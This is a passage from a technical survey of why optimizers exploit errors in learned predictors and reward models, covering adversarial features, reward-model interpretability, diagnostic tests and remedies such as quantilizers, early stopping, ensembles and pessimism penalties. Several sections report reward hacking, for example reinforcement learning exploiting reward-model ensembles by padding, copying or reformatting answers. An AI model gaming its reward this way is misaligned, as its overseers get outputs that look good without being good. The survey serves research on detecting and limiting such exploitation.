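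In reply, Ilyas and colleagues said they had never claimed that every adversarial example comes from a real pattern. They also observed that the alterations which did not transfer to other networks were the ones that taught a new network nothing. Whether an error transfers is therefore useful evidence about its origin. An error that separately trained predictors share probably comes from the data, and one that belongs to a single set of weights is much closer to pure noise. (The data may of course be faulty, as the halved positions in the Wall task were.)

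Later papers keep both categories but disagree about what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small, predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are as useful as ordinary features, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates samples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one set of weights. All these experiments used image classifiers. Nakkiran found that the search method determines which kind of error it finds, and nobody seems to have measured which kind a planner's search finds more often.

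### Reading a CoinRun value function

When errors do follow visible features, researchers can sometimes trace a score back to objects in the picture. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this in *Understanding RL Vision* for an agent playing the original version of CoinRun. Only the coin earns reward, so the agent's value function estimates the chance of finishing the level, slightly discounted for delay.

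They divided the network at its third layer. Let A(x) be that layer's activity when the network receives picture x, and let F be the rest of the calculation, so that V(x) = F(A(x)). The *attribution* of the value to each unit in the layer is

$$A(x)\odot\int_0^1\nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\,d\alpha$$

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. In effect, the method raises all the units from zero to their actual activity together and credits each with the change in value it causes on the way. The credits add up to V(x) − F(0), so they account for the whole difference from the baseline. The researchers then combined units that contributed in similar ways and looked up the game pictures that activated each group most. The groups corresponded to coins, buzzsaws, enemies moving left and other recognisable objects.

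To find errors, the researchers looked for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the network had predicted. At one such moment, the estimated chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% because the network responded to a curved, yellow-brown background shape next to a wall as if it were a coin. At another, it dropped from 94% to 85% because the crouching agent resembled a buzzsaw. Each error lasted a single frame and did not affect the agent's behaviour. A planner might be more vulnerable than this agent to the first error, since it could choose a route for the extra three percentage points. The errors don't fit neatly into either category, because people can describe their causes but they occur only in unusual arrangements of objects.

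An attribution map can look convincing and still be wrong, so Hilton and colleagues tested theirs by editing the network. If v is the direction in the layer's activity that represents buzzsaws, multiplying by

$$P=I-\frac{vv^{\top}}{\|v\|^2}$$

removes that direction before the next layer receives it. Over 10,000 levels, the share that the agent failed by hitting a buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its failures from enemies hardly changed. Removing the direction for enemies moving left raised those failures from 0.16% to 4.69%.

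The edit removed only some of the network's information about buzzsaws. When the researchers instead made buzzsaws invisible, the unedited agent failed 32.2% of levels by hitting them, so the edited network must have had other ways to detect them. The researchers counted the agent's failures but did not report how the edit changed the estimated values. Because the actor and critic share this layer, the edit is stronger evidence of what the direction represents than of how much it adds to the estimated value.

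The maps also cannot show which of two features the network would follow if they were separated. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. A value function that should rise by 2% there could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, and its values in training would be the same either way. When Langosco and colleagues separated the two, their critic followed the wall. This does not contradict the coin detector Hilton and colleagues found, because Langosco and colleagues trained a different network on a slightly different version of the game. But it shows why a predictor needs testing on pictures that separate cues which usually appear together.

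Some networks have few features that people can interpret. Hilton and colleagues trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two of the researchers judged whether each network's main features made sense. On average, they judged that 20% of the features did after training on 100 levels and 84% after 100,000, though these judgments were subjective and only partly blind. The agents' success rate on new levels rose from about 63% to over 99%. One agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how many steps remained, using irrelevant background objects, so its value function was full of regularities that would look like noise to an engineer. The researchers ask whether such features are related to the non-robust features in the dispute over adversarial examples.

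### Scoring every one-word answer

Reward models for text allow an unusually thorough search, because the number of possible one-word answers is limited. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word, word fragment or symbol that a language model treats as a unit. Reward models built on Google's Gemma have about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000.

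Two models from the same developer gave quite different results. One scored "LOVE" highest and gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence. The other scored "freedom" highest and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups.

The researchers compared the models with people using 1.8 million choices that visitors to a website had made between pairs of things, people and concepts. The average Kendall's τ was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the visitors. Ignoring ties, this means that two models put a random pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time, and a model and the visitors did so about 65% of the time. One would expect the models to agree more with each other than with people if they shared errors. But the visitors were not a representative sample,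 they saw images, and they answered a different question from the models ("Which do you rank higher?").

Individual items suggest that the models share some errors but not others. Five of the ten models gave their highest score to "Unconditional love", but one gave it to "Sports bra" and another to "Gödel, Escher, Bach". A system that used either of those two models to search for the best answer would return one that a second reward model would probably reject. The item "Black people" ranked around 200th among the visitors but around 6,600th on average among the models, out of more than 7,000 items. With an average that low, at most one of the ten models could have placed it in the top thousand. Christian and colleagues suspect that the low ranking is a side effect of training against harmful answers, because references to such groups appear disproportionately often in the rejected examples.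 Averaging the ten models would not remove this error, though it would correct the one for "Sports bra".

Reward models can also share errors because developers built them on the same language model. Christian and colleagues found that reward models tended to score common words higher than rare ones, a pattern that may be left over from learning to predict text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama favour words about agency, such as "freedom", while those built on Gemma favour words about communion, such as "love". The original language models had the same preferences. Reward models built on the same language model are therefore not independent, even if their developers used different human ratings.

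One-word answers are easy to search but unlike most of what a language model writes. Christian and colleagues also searched for longer answers, using gradients to choose which tokens to swap. For the model that scored "LOVE" highly, the three-token answer "** LIFE." scored 9.4, about twice as much as any single token. The two asterisks are markup for bold text. A longer search, without the one-word limit, produced an answer that ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" These answers are ungrammatical but contain many recognisable cues, including formatting and warmth. Like Jenner's artificial dog, they seem to combine a model's real preferences with errors that only an optimizer would find.

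### Features inside reward models

Most reward models end in a simple step that helps with inspection. The network turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers h, and the reward is

$$r=w\cdot h+b$$

where w is a fixed list of weights. If a cue such as length corresponds to a direction p in h, with length 1, an engineer can remove it by replacing h with h − (p·h)p. Fein and colleagues found p by subtracting the average h for concise correct answers from the average h for wordy ones. For the older DeBERTa model, removing this direction cut the correlation between score and length on a separate benchmark from 0.61 to 0.07. One direction therefore carried most of the cue.

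Sycophancy was harder to isolate. When Fein and colleagues removed the direction for agreement with the user, they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses. A cue can therefore affect a model's scores consistently without being represented separately in the network.

An edit can also show how much a cue affects which answers a model selects. In one test, reward models chose among 64 answers to each school mathematics problem. Removing the length direction almost eliminated the correlation between length and score among answers to the same problem, but accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so length evidently did not cause most of the wrong choices.

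The formula alone is not enough to find the right part of the network to edit. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) ranked 64 components in each of two reward models, both by their direct contribution to w·h and by how much the reward changed when a component's activity on a better answer was replaced with its activity on a worse one. The average correlation between the two rankings was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other, so a large contribution did not indicate a large effect. In one comparison, the last layers contributed most, but replacing activity in the earliest layers changed the reward most. These figures come from only three pairs of answers per model.

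Directions named after concepts can also be misleading. In one of Nadaf's models, adding the direction for confidence raised the reward by 0.77 per unit, and adding the direction for hedging, nearly the opposite concept, raised it by 0.71. The two directions probably share something that their names don't describe.

Other researchers use an algorithm to find candidate features. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that learns to rebuild h from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Because the reward is linear in h, each direction has a fixed weight in the score. *IR³* (2026) uses these weights to list the features that raise or lower the reward. *SteerRM* (2026) finds formatting features by comparing answers that differ only in format, and suppresses those features when the reward model scores an answer. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) trains a classifier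 on sparse autoencoder features to detect unstable preferences, which may be closer to noise.

Researchers need to check the labels they give these features. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained an autoencoder on reasoning that had earned high or low rewards. Most of the features that appeared to separate good reasoning from bad tracked whether a solution looked finished. An autoencoder trained without the rewards did not separate the two groups at all.

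The most demanding check is to edit the reward model, train a language model against it, and see whether the unwanted behaviour disappears. Nadaf proposed this experiment but did not run it. *BiasReducer* (2026) reports that language models trained with its edited reward models were less wordy and less sycophantic.

### Five tests

If a planner keeps choosing bad plans and the known-solution probe has shown that the scores are at fault, the tests below can help an engineer decide which kind of error the predictor makes. A dagger (†) marks an expectation based on theory or inference that no study appears to have tested directly.

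| Test | If the predictor has a coherent proxy concept | If it has exploitable noise | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain with other random seeds | Most new predictors overrate the same plans | Each new predictor overrates different plans | Ambiguous data can lead different seeds to different proxies, as in the maze experiments. Faulty labels can give every seed the same scattered-looking errors. |
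| Vary one cue at a time | The score follows the cue, even in unfamiliar situations | No cue changes the score consistently† | Engineers test only the cues they think of, and changing one cue often changes others. |
| Enlarge the search budget | True value drops once the search finds plans with the cue, and the winners share it† | True value keeps rising if errors are light-tailed and independent of it; otherwise it may level off or fall, and the winners have little in common† | Both kinds of error can produce the same curve. A small budget may miss a rare cue. |
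| Have people judge the top-scored plans | The bad plans share a flaw that people can describe | The plans are bad for unrelated reasons† | People cannot see non-robust features, and judges may have the same bias as the raters. |
| Edit the suspected feature | The errors shrink and other scores hardly change | No single edit removes more than a few errors† | The network may detect the cue in another way, or use the same direction for something useful. |

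The tests are more informative together. If an error recurs with new seeds but people see no common flaw in the winning plans, the likely causes are faulty labels or a pattern people don't perceive. KataGo's ring weakness was partly shared and easy to describe once found, but a test that varied familiar cues would probably have missed it.

Most of the daggers are in the noise column. Researchers have often planted a cue in a predictor or searched for one, but they have rarely added random errors to a good predictor and then let a planner search against it, apart from Jia and colleagues' rounding experiment. A direct check of the table would add a cue to one copy of an accurate predictor and random errors to another, then run all five tests on both.

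## Trials of remedies for exploitable noise

Engineers can reduce the harm from scattered errors without knowing what the errors are. They can limit the search, keep the planner close to behaviour they already trust, average the scores of several predictors, or penalise any plan whose score is uncertain. Each remedy also rules out some good plans.

### Limiting the search

The simplest remedy is to score fewer candidates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways true reward can respond to more optimization: it may rise, fall, rise then fall, or fall then rise. When it rises then falls, the best search budget is at the peak, which the paper calls the *hacking threshold*. Finding the peak requires some information about true values. With errors like predictor B's, which are light-tailed and independent of true value, there is no peak, and searching less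 only reduces the true value obtained.

A *quantilizer* searches widely but doesn't insist on the top plan. Suppose a trusted process, such as imitation of past harvests, proposes plan a with probability P(a). The quantilizer scores many of these proposals and picks one at random from the best-scoring fraction q, so its probability Q(a) of choosing any plan is at most P(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm that plan a would do, and no harm is negative, then

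$$E_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a P(a)\,c(a)=\frac{E_P[c]}{q}$$

A quantilizer with q = 1% therefore does at most 100 times as much harm, on average, as the trusted process. The bound holds for every kind of prediction error because its derivation doesn't use the scores. For robot A, 5% of proposals lead to the tree with unripe red fruit. A quantilizer with q = 10% goes there half the time, while a planner that takes the best of 100 candidates goes there 99.4% of the time. If only one proposal in 10,000 led to the tree, a quantilizer with q = 1% would go there at most 1% of the time, however many plans it scored.

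Best-of-N has a similar guarantee, since it returns plan a with probability at most N·P(a). By this measure, taking the best of 100 plans is as safe as using a quantilizer with q = 1%, though the quantilizer gets slightly more value. In the earlier example, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the quantilizer's average true value is 1.88, compared with 1.77 for the best of 100. But the best of 10,000 plans averages 2.72, so the quantilizer gives up almost a third of that value if the errors really are this harmless.

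Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how well any selection method can do with an imperfect reward model. Let π₀ be the original language model and π the distribution of the answers that a method selects. They measure the reward model's mean squared error ε² on ordinary answers from π₀, and define a *coverage* coefficient

$$C=E_{a\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\right]$$

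which is large when π favours answers that π₀ seldom gives. For a quantilizer that uses π₀ as its trusted process, C is 1/q. If e(a) is the reward model's error on answer a, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$E_{\pi}|e|=E_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}|e|\right]\le\sqrt{E_{\pi_0}\!\left[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\Big)^{2}\right]E_{\pi_0}[e^2]}=\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

A typical error of 0.02 on ordinary answers could thus become an average error of 0.2 on the answers that a quantilizer with q = 1% selects. Better selection methods can help, but Huang and colleagues prove that every method does worse on some problem than a policy with coverage C, by at least √(Cε²)/4, which is 0.05 in this example.

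They also prove that best-of-N gets worse once N is too large. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, subtracts a penalty that grows with C, and they prove that its performance stops deteriorating beyond a certain point, however many answers it samples. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell, while the new method's accuracy levelled off. A penalty on C also prevents the exploitation of heavy-tailed errors that KL penalties allow. The change in the earlier example produces a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats, but it makes C about 100,000.

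### Provable early stopping

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) works out when to stop optimizing an imperfect reward function in an environment with finitely many states and actions. It describes a policy by a list η of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The policy's expected total reward is the product η·R, where R lists the rewards. The achievable lists η form a solid with flat sides. Optimization at first moves through this solid in the direction of the proxy reward R₁. When it reaches a side, it has to turn and follow that side, and the true reward may then start to fall.

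Suppose the true reward's direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's, ignoring any differences that no policy can affect. If the next step makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, it makes an angle of at most φ + θ with the true one. The true reward therefore can't fall as long as φ + θ is below 90°, which is the same as cos φ > sin θ. Because the proxy reward gained per unit of distance is proportional to cos φ, Karwowski and colleagues stop at the first step where

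$$\frac{J_{1}(\pi_{i+1})-J_{1}(\pi_i)}{\|\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\|}<\sin\theta\;\|R_1\|$$

Here J₁ is the expected total proxy reward, and ‖R₁‖ is the length of the proxy reward vector after removing the part that no policy can affect. With θ = 30°, for example, optimization stops when the proxy reward rises at less than half its steepest possible rate.

Tests of the early-stopping rule covered small grids, trees and randomly generated environments, with 30,400 data points in all. Ordinary optimization raised the true reward and then lowered it in 19.3% of cases. Early stopping prevented every such drop, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it has to stop as soon as any reward function within the assumed angle of the proxy would fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising.

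The guarantee depends on an upper limit for θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgments or from the amount of training data. Either estimate could be badly wrong if the environment changes. In the training orchard, counting red fruit and counting ripe fruit give each policy the same reward, so the angle θ between them is zero. An engineer who used that figure in the new orchard would never stop training early.

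Engineers can also collect new training data from the policy's current outputs, rather than keep the policy near the existing data. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports experiments that retrained the reward model after each round of optimization, with a larger reward model standing in for human raters. Keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds worked much better than the alternatives. Most methods gained little after three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after four.

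### What averaging can and cannot remove

Suppose K predictors have errors e₁, …, e_K, each with variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, divided by K²:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{K\sigma^2+K(K-1)\rho\sigma^2}{K^2}=\sigma^2\left[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\right]$$

If ρ = 0.5, averaging five predictors reduces the variance to 0.6σ², and averaging ten reduces it to 0.55σ². No number of predictors gets it below 0.5σ². When a planner compares 100 equally good plans, its overestimate of the plan it picks falls from 2.51σ with one predictor to 1.94σ with five, and can't fall below 1.77σ.

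The formula is easier to interpret if each error has a shared part s and an individual part uⱼ, so that eⱼ = s + uⱼ, and the parts are independent of one another. Averaging then gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\mathrm{Var}(s)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{K},\qquad E[\text{disagreement}]=\frac{K-1}{K}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

where disagreement is the variance of the K scores for a plan. The shared part survives averaging in full and contributes nothing to disagreement.

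If all five predictors in an ensemble count red fruit, they all give the unripe tree the same score of ten. Averaging can make this mistake more frequent. Predictor C, which counts red fruit with a random error of one fruit, ranks the tree above a nine-fruit route about 76% of the time. The average of five such predictors with independent random errors does so about 94% of the time, because averaging reduces the noise that can obscure the one-fruit difference.

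Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that this blindness cannot be fixed from within the ensemble. Adding some function h(a) to the true value of each plan a, and subtracting the same h(a) from every predictor's error, leaves any set of scores unchanged. The orchard's scores are therefore equally consistent with a company that wants red fruit and has five perfect predictors, and with one that wants ripe fruit and has five predictors that are wrong about the tree. No statistic computed from the scores alone can distinguish these cases, so the engineer needs outside evidence of true value.

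They also give a guarantee for a planner that takes the best of N candidates by the ensemble's average score. If v is the variance of the average error, and the errors are normal or have tails no heavier than this, then

$$E[\text{overestimate}]\le \bar b+\sqrt{2v\ln N},\qquad E[\text{value lost}]\le 2\sqrt{2v\ln N}$$

where b̄ is an average offset that affects every answer to the same prompt equally, and the value lost is measured against the best of the N candidates. With σ = 1, ρ = 0.5, five predictors and N = 100, the limit on the value lost is 4.7, compared with 6.1 for a single predictor. It is a loose limit. In simulations with normal errors, the value lost never exceeded 12% of it. The errors may depend on true value, so the bound also covers shared concepts, provided v includes them, but an engineer can't measure that part of v from disagreement.

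The guarantee also assumes that v describes the candidates the planner considers. If the planner uses earlier scores to propose new candidates, the limit on the errors must still hold each time it does so. A planner such as CEM could easily violate this condition by moving towards plans that the predictors overrate.

An engineer might estimate the shared error by comparing the ensemble with a stronger evaluator. But any noise in that evaluator appears in every predictor's estimated error, so it looks like shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that two evaluators with independent errors would solve this problem, but such evaluators are difficult to find. Two evaluators from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K and −0.21 on open-ended questions. A version of the guarantee that doesn't assume a particular tail would have needed about 100,000 pairs of answers to be informative,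 and Afrin and Shihab had 80.

In a test on real models, five reward models scored 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K problems. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer 10% of the time, compared with 37% for a perfect selector. Using all five models instead of one increased the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). No more elaborate way of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average. In a related test, four evaluators were only about as useful as 1.5 independent ones. The language model that wrote the answers was very small and solved about 3% of the problems, so these figures may not apply to stronger systems.

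### Early trials of reward-model ensembles

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) built an ensemble from copies of one pretrained language model. They gave each copy a new final layer with random weights and trained it on a different resampling of the human comparisons. They hoped to use disagreement among the ensemble members to decide which new comparisons to collect. Afrin and Shihab report that this worked no better than choosing at random, and that the estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to actual error.

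Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, were more successful. They repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-standard experiment with open models, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters and five much smaller proxies. The five had identical training data but different random seeds, which changed the final layer's starting weights and the order of the data. To imitate disagreement among human raters, Coste and colleagues also ran the experiment with 25% of the labels flipped. They combined the five scores in three ways:

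$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1K\sum_j R_j,\qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\min_j R_j,\qquad R_{\text{penalized}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_j(R_j)$$

In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than a single reward model's when the labels were correct, and about 75% higher when labels were flipped. Optimizing the worst-case or penalized score led to no overoptimization in either case, but optimizing the mean did when labels were flipped. A single member that greatly overrates an answer can still raise the mean.

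Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The ensemble's worst-case and penalized scores reduced it but eliminated it only with a KL penalty, for which a weight of 0.01 was enough. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2, which significantly lowered the final gold score. In this experiment, the ensemble let the policy make improvements that a strong KL penalty would have prevented.

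The design favours ensembles, because if all five members learned a bias towards long answers from the gold model, that bias would not count as an error. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preference data for two of its three tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion about ensembles.

To make the predictors differ more, they also pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, using different random seeds. They then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models per task at each size. These had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. On summarizing Reddit posts, for example, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Models with the same pretraining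 tended to overrate each other's choices.

Eisenstein and colleagues then compared five-member ensembles on the Reddit task, using best-of-N to select summaries and a larger reward model to judge them. Summaries chosen by the average of five separately pretrained models beat ordinary summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five models that differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single model. Separate pretraining helps because it changes the features a reward model uses to compute its score. Models fine-tuned from one pretrained network start with the same features, so they are more likely to make the same mistakes on unfamiliar answers. Separate pretraining therefore lowers ρ in the variance formula.

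It didn't lower ρ to zero. The researchers found five ways in which reinforcement learning exploited the ensemble:

- Helpful-assistant answers turned into lists. About 8% of answers in the preference data had this format, whether or not raters preferred them, but the share rose to around 50% with the ensemble and with three of its five members.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- They also copied passages from the original post that were twice as long.
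- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter.
- These summaries also left out more numbers.

These errors are consistent and easy to describe, so they look like coherent proxy concepts. Some exaggerate a slight tendency in the training data, such as the raters' mild preference for longer summaries. The researchers suggest that the ensemble members disagree about borderline cases but extrapolate in the same direction far from the training data. A disagreement penalty would then be weakest on the answers where it matters most. Faulty training data can also weaken the penalty, as the halved positions in the Wall task probably did.

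The judge can share the errors too. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when they replaced the judge with a language model that had not learned from the same preference data.

Running several reward models takes a lot of compute, so Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, tried to get similar benefits from one. They copy parts of a network into eight "experts", train them on preference data, and average the experts' weights into a single ordinary network. With a small language model, two of three versions generally reached higher gold scores during reinforcement learning than four-member ensembles. The gold scores still fell after peaking. Even the most accurate version matched human choices on only 58% to 61% of test comparisons, and the gold model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models it was used to evaluate.

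### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

*Pessimism* means choosing plans by a cautious estimate of their value instead of the best guess. Coste and colleagues' penalized score is one example, but it works only where the members disagree. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead penalize answers that look unlike the ones a language model usually writes. They train a small network p to reproduce the internal features h of a reward model on typical answers. The network reproduces unfamiliar features less accurately, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity:

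$$\text{score}(a)=\hat r(a)-\lambda\,\|p(a)-h(a)\|^2$$

They trained p only on answers to GSM8K problems and tested it on GSM8K, the harder mathematics problems of MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best N, then at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| reward model alone | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
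| reward model with penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues describe accuracy there as improving steadily with N, although their figures show a small drop by the end. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked best. This weakens the evidence for the combined method, because much of the benefit seems to come from choosing typical answers. In Yu and colleagues' example, the penalty was larger for a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format than for a short, correct one that followed it. A simple format check might have achieved part of the gain.

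The method needs a network that reproduces the features well, but not too well. The larger networks tested reproduced them more accurately but were less useful, apparently because they also reproduced unfamiliar features well. The source of the features also mattered. Accuracy at N = 512 was 81.0% with features from the reward model and at most 74.9% with features from a random network.

### When the same remedies limit a coherent proxy

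A penalty on unfamiliar plans can stop a planner from pursuing a coherent proxy if the proxy departs from the goal only far from the training data. For example, the orchard robot's recorded harvests include nothing like spraying green fruit with red paint, so a quantilizer based on them would rarely propose it, and Yu and colleagues' penalty would probably lower its score. The route to the unripe tree looks familiar, so neither method would exclude it. The quantilizer would still limit how often the robot goes there, but the penalty might make the robot go there more often.

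Ensembles help when their members have learned different concepts, as the maze agents trained with different random seeds sometimes did. Suppose three of five predictors count red fruit and two measure softness. They give the unripe tree scores of 10, 10, 10, 0 and 0, and they all give a good route a 9. The tree's mean score is 6 and its worst-case score is 0, so a planner using either rule takes the good route. The tree's median score is 10, so a planner using the median would drive to the tree. The mean would still work if only one member measured softness, because the tree would then score 8. But all of these rules fail if every member counts red fruit, and training with a few new seeds may not produce a different concept.

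The same caution can reject excellent plans. If the new orchard also has a tree with twelve ripe yellow fruit, the three predictors that count red fruit give it a score of zero. Its mean score is 4.8, so the planner again takes the nine-fruit route and loses three fruit. A strong enough penalty on unfamiliar plans would have the same effect, because the robot has never picked yellow fruit. Yu and colleagues make a similar complaint about InferenceTimePessimism, which they say is too conservative and rarely beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N. (Block helped to write both papers.)

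Adjusting the strength of the penalty doesn't fully solve this problem. The painted fruit and the yellow fruit are both unlike anything in the training data, so a penalty strong enough to exclude one may exclude the other. To keep the yellow fruit and reject the painted fruit, the company needs evidence about ripeness, which a measure of unfamiliarity doesn't provide.

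## Trials of remedies for a coherent proxy concept

To find out whether a predictor has learned "red" or "ripe", the company needs a case where the two differ. Both concepts give the same count for every basket from the training orchard, so a million more of those baskets would not show which one the predictor learned. For a basket of ten red, unripe fruit, "red" gives a count of ten and "ripe" gives zero.

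Suppose a learner begins with odds of 99 to 1 that the labels count red fruit rather than ripe fruit, perhaps because redness is easier to detect. Ordinary baskets leave these odds unchanged. A rater who gives the wrong one of the two answers 5% of the time then labels the disputed basket zero. That label is 19 times as likely if the labels count ripe fruit (0.95/0.05), so the odds drop to 99 to 19. A second independent label of zero shifts the odds to 361 to 99 in favor of ripe fruit, and a third raises them to about 69 to 1.

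Testing on held-out data from the same source doesn't reveal the problem either. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise enlarged hearts in real, correctly labelled chest X-rays. They selected the images so that every enlarged heart in the training data was X-rayed from one angle and every healthy heart from another. The network correctly classified 97.9% of the validation images, which followed the same pattern, but only 39.6% of the 53 test images that reversed it.

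An ordinary network may learn little from one disputed basket, because one label among thousands hardly affects its training loss. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, or about 2,000 levels, mostly solved the problem. A single label can have more effect if it is used only to choose between predictors that have already learned different concepts.

### Learning several concepts and choosing one

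Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, developed a method that works this way:

1. Train one network with a shared body and several output layers, called heads. Every head learns to reproduce the labels in the training data.
2. At the same time, run the heads on unlabelled examples from the new setting and push their predictions there towards statistical independence.
3. Find the unlabelled examples on which the heads disagree most, and ask a person to label a few of them.
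4. Keep the head that gets the most of these right.

For step 2, training minimizes the mutual information between each pair of heads,

$$I(f_i,f_j)=\sum_{a,b}P(f_i=a,\,f_j=b)\,\ln\frac{P(f_i=a,\,f_j=b)}{P(f_i=a)\,P(f_j=b)}$$

which is zero when one head's prediction carries no information about the other's. Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough. A head could then give the opposite of another head's answer on every new example, and both would still rely on the same feature.

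One test used pictures of waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds. Lee and colleagues removed every training picture in which bird and background did not match, so the background predicted the label perfectly. They measured each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. Their two-head method scored 82.4%. An ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%, and using labels to choose the better of the two raised this only to 36.0%. Both networks had apparently learned to rely on the background, so choosing between them could help little.

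With four labelled examples from the new setting, the method did better than two alternatives that had 128. One alternative added the examples to the training data, and the other used them to retrain the network's last layer. In another test, each picture showed a handwritten digit beside a photograph of a vehicle, and the two always matched in training. Once they no longer matched, standard methods did no better than guessing, while Lee and colleagues' method reached over 75% accuracy. One label was enough to pick the better head. Lee and colleagues could also pick it without any new label, by looking at a map of the pixels each head used.

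The unlabelled examples must include some that separate the concepts. If the company's photographs of the new orchard showed no red unripe fruit, the "red" and "ripe" heads would agree on every photograph. Every head may also fail to learn a difficult concept. In a test with four pictures side by side, any of which predicted the training label, the best of four heads reached 99.4% accuracy on the easiest picture but only 53.4% on the hardest, where guessing gives 50%. A network trained only on the hardest picture reached 68.7%. Results were also mixed when the training data contained some exceptions to the misleading pattern. On a set of celebrity photographs, the method's worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. A rival method reached 81.1% when tuned with labels marking the misleading cue, and 40.6% without them.

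*Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) applies a similar idea to reward models. The method trains many reward heads, then gives more weight to those that best fit a small labelled set from the new setting, with no further training. In the earlier ensemble, three predictors count red fruit and two measure softness. If a label of zero for the unripe tree moves 90% of the weight to the softness predictors, that tree's score falls to 1. The tree with twelve ripe yellow fruit scores 10.8, so the planner chooses it over the nine-fruit route. A planner that only penalized disagreement among the predictors would have avoided both trees.

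### Reading a stated reward in its context

Engineers sometimes write a reward function by hand, and it can contain the same ambiguity. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat such a function as evidence about what its designer wants, valid only for the environment the designer had in mind. They assume that a designer whose true preferences are w* will write the reward weights w̃ with probability

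$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(\beta\,w^*\!\cdot\tilde\phi\big)$$

where φ̃ lists the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment, such as the number of red fruit picked, and β measures how careful the designer is. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work back from w̃ to w*. If two reward functions would lead to the same behaviour in training, the written reward gives no reason to prefer either.

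In the training orchard, every fruit is either both red and soft or neither. Suppose the company writes "one point per red fruit". The robot can infer that a red, soft fruit is worth one point, but not how much of that point comes from each property. The red, hard fruit on the unripe tree could be worth anything from 0 to 10 points in total, while the nine-fruit route is worth 9 however the point is split. A robot that ranks plans by their worst case takes the nine-fruit route.

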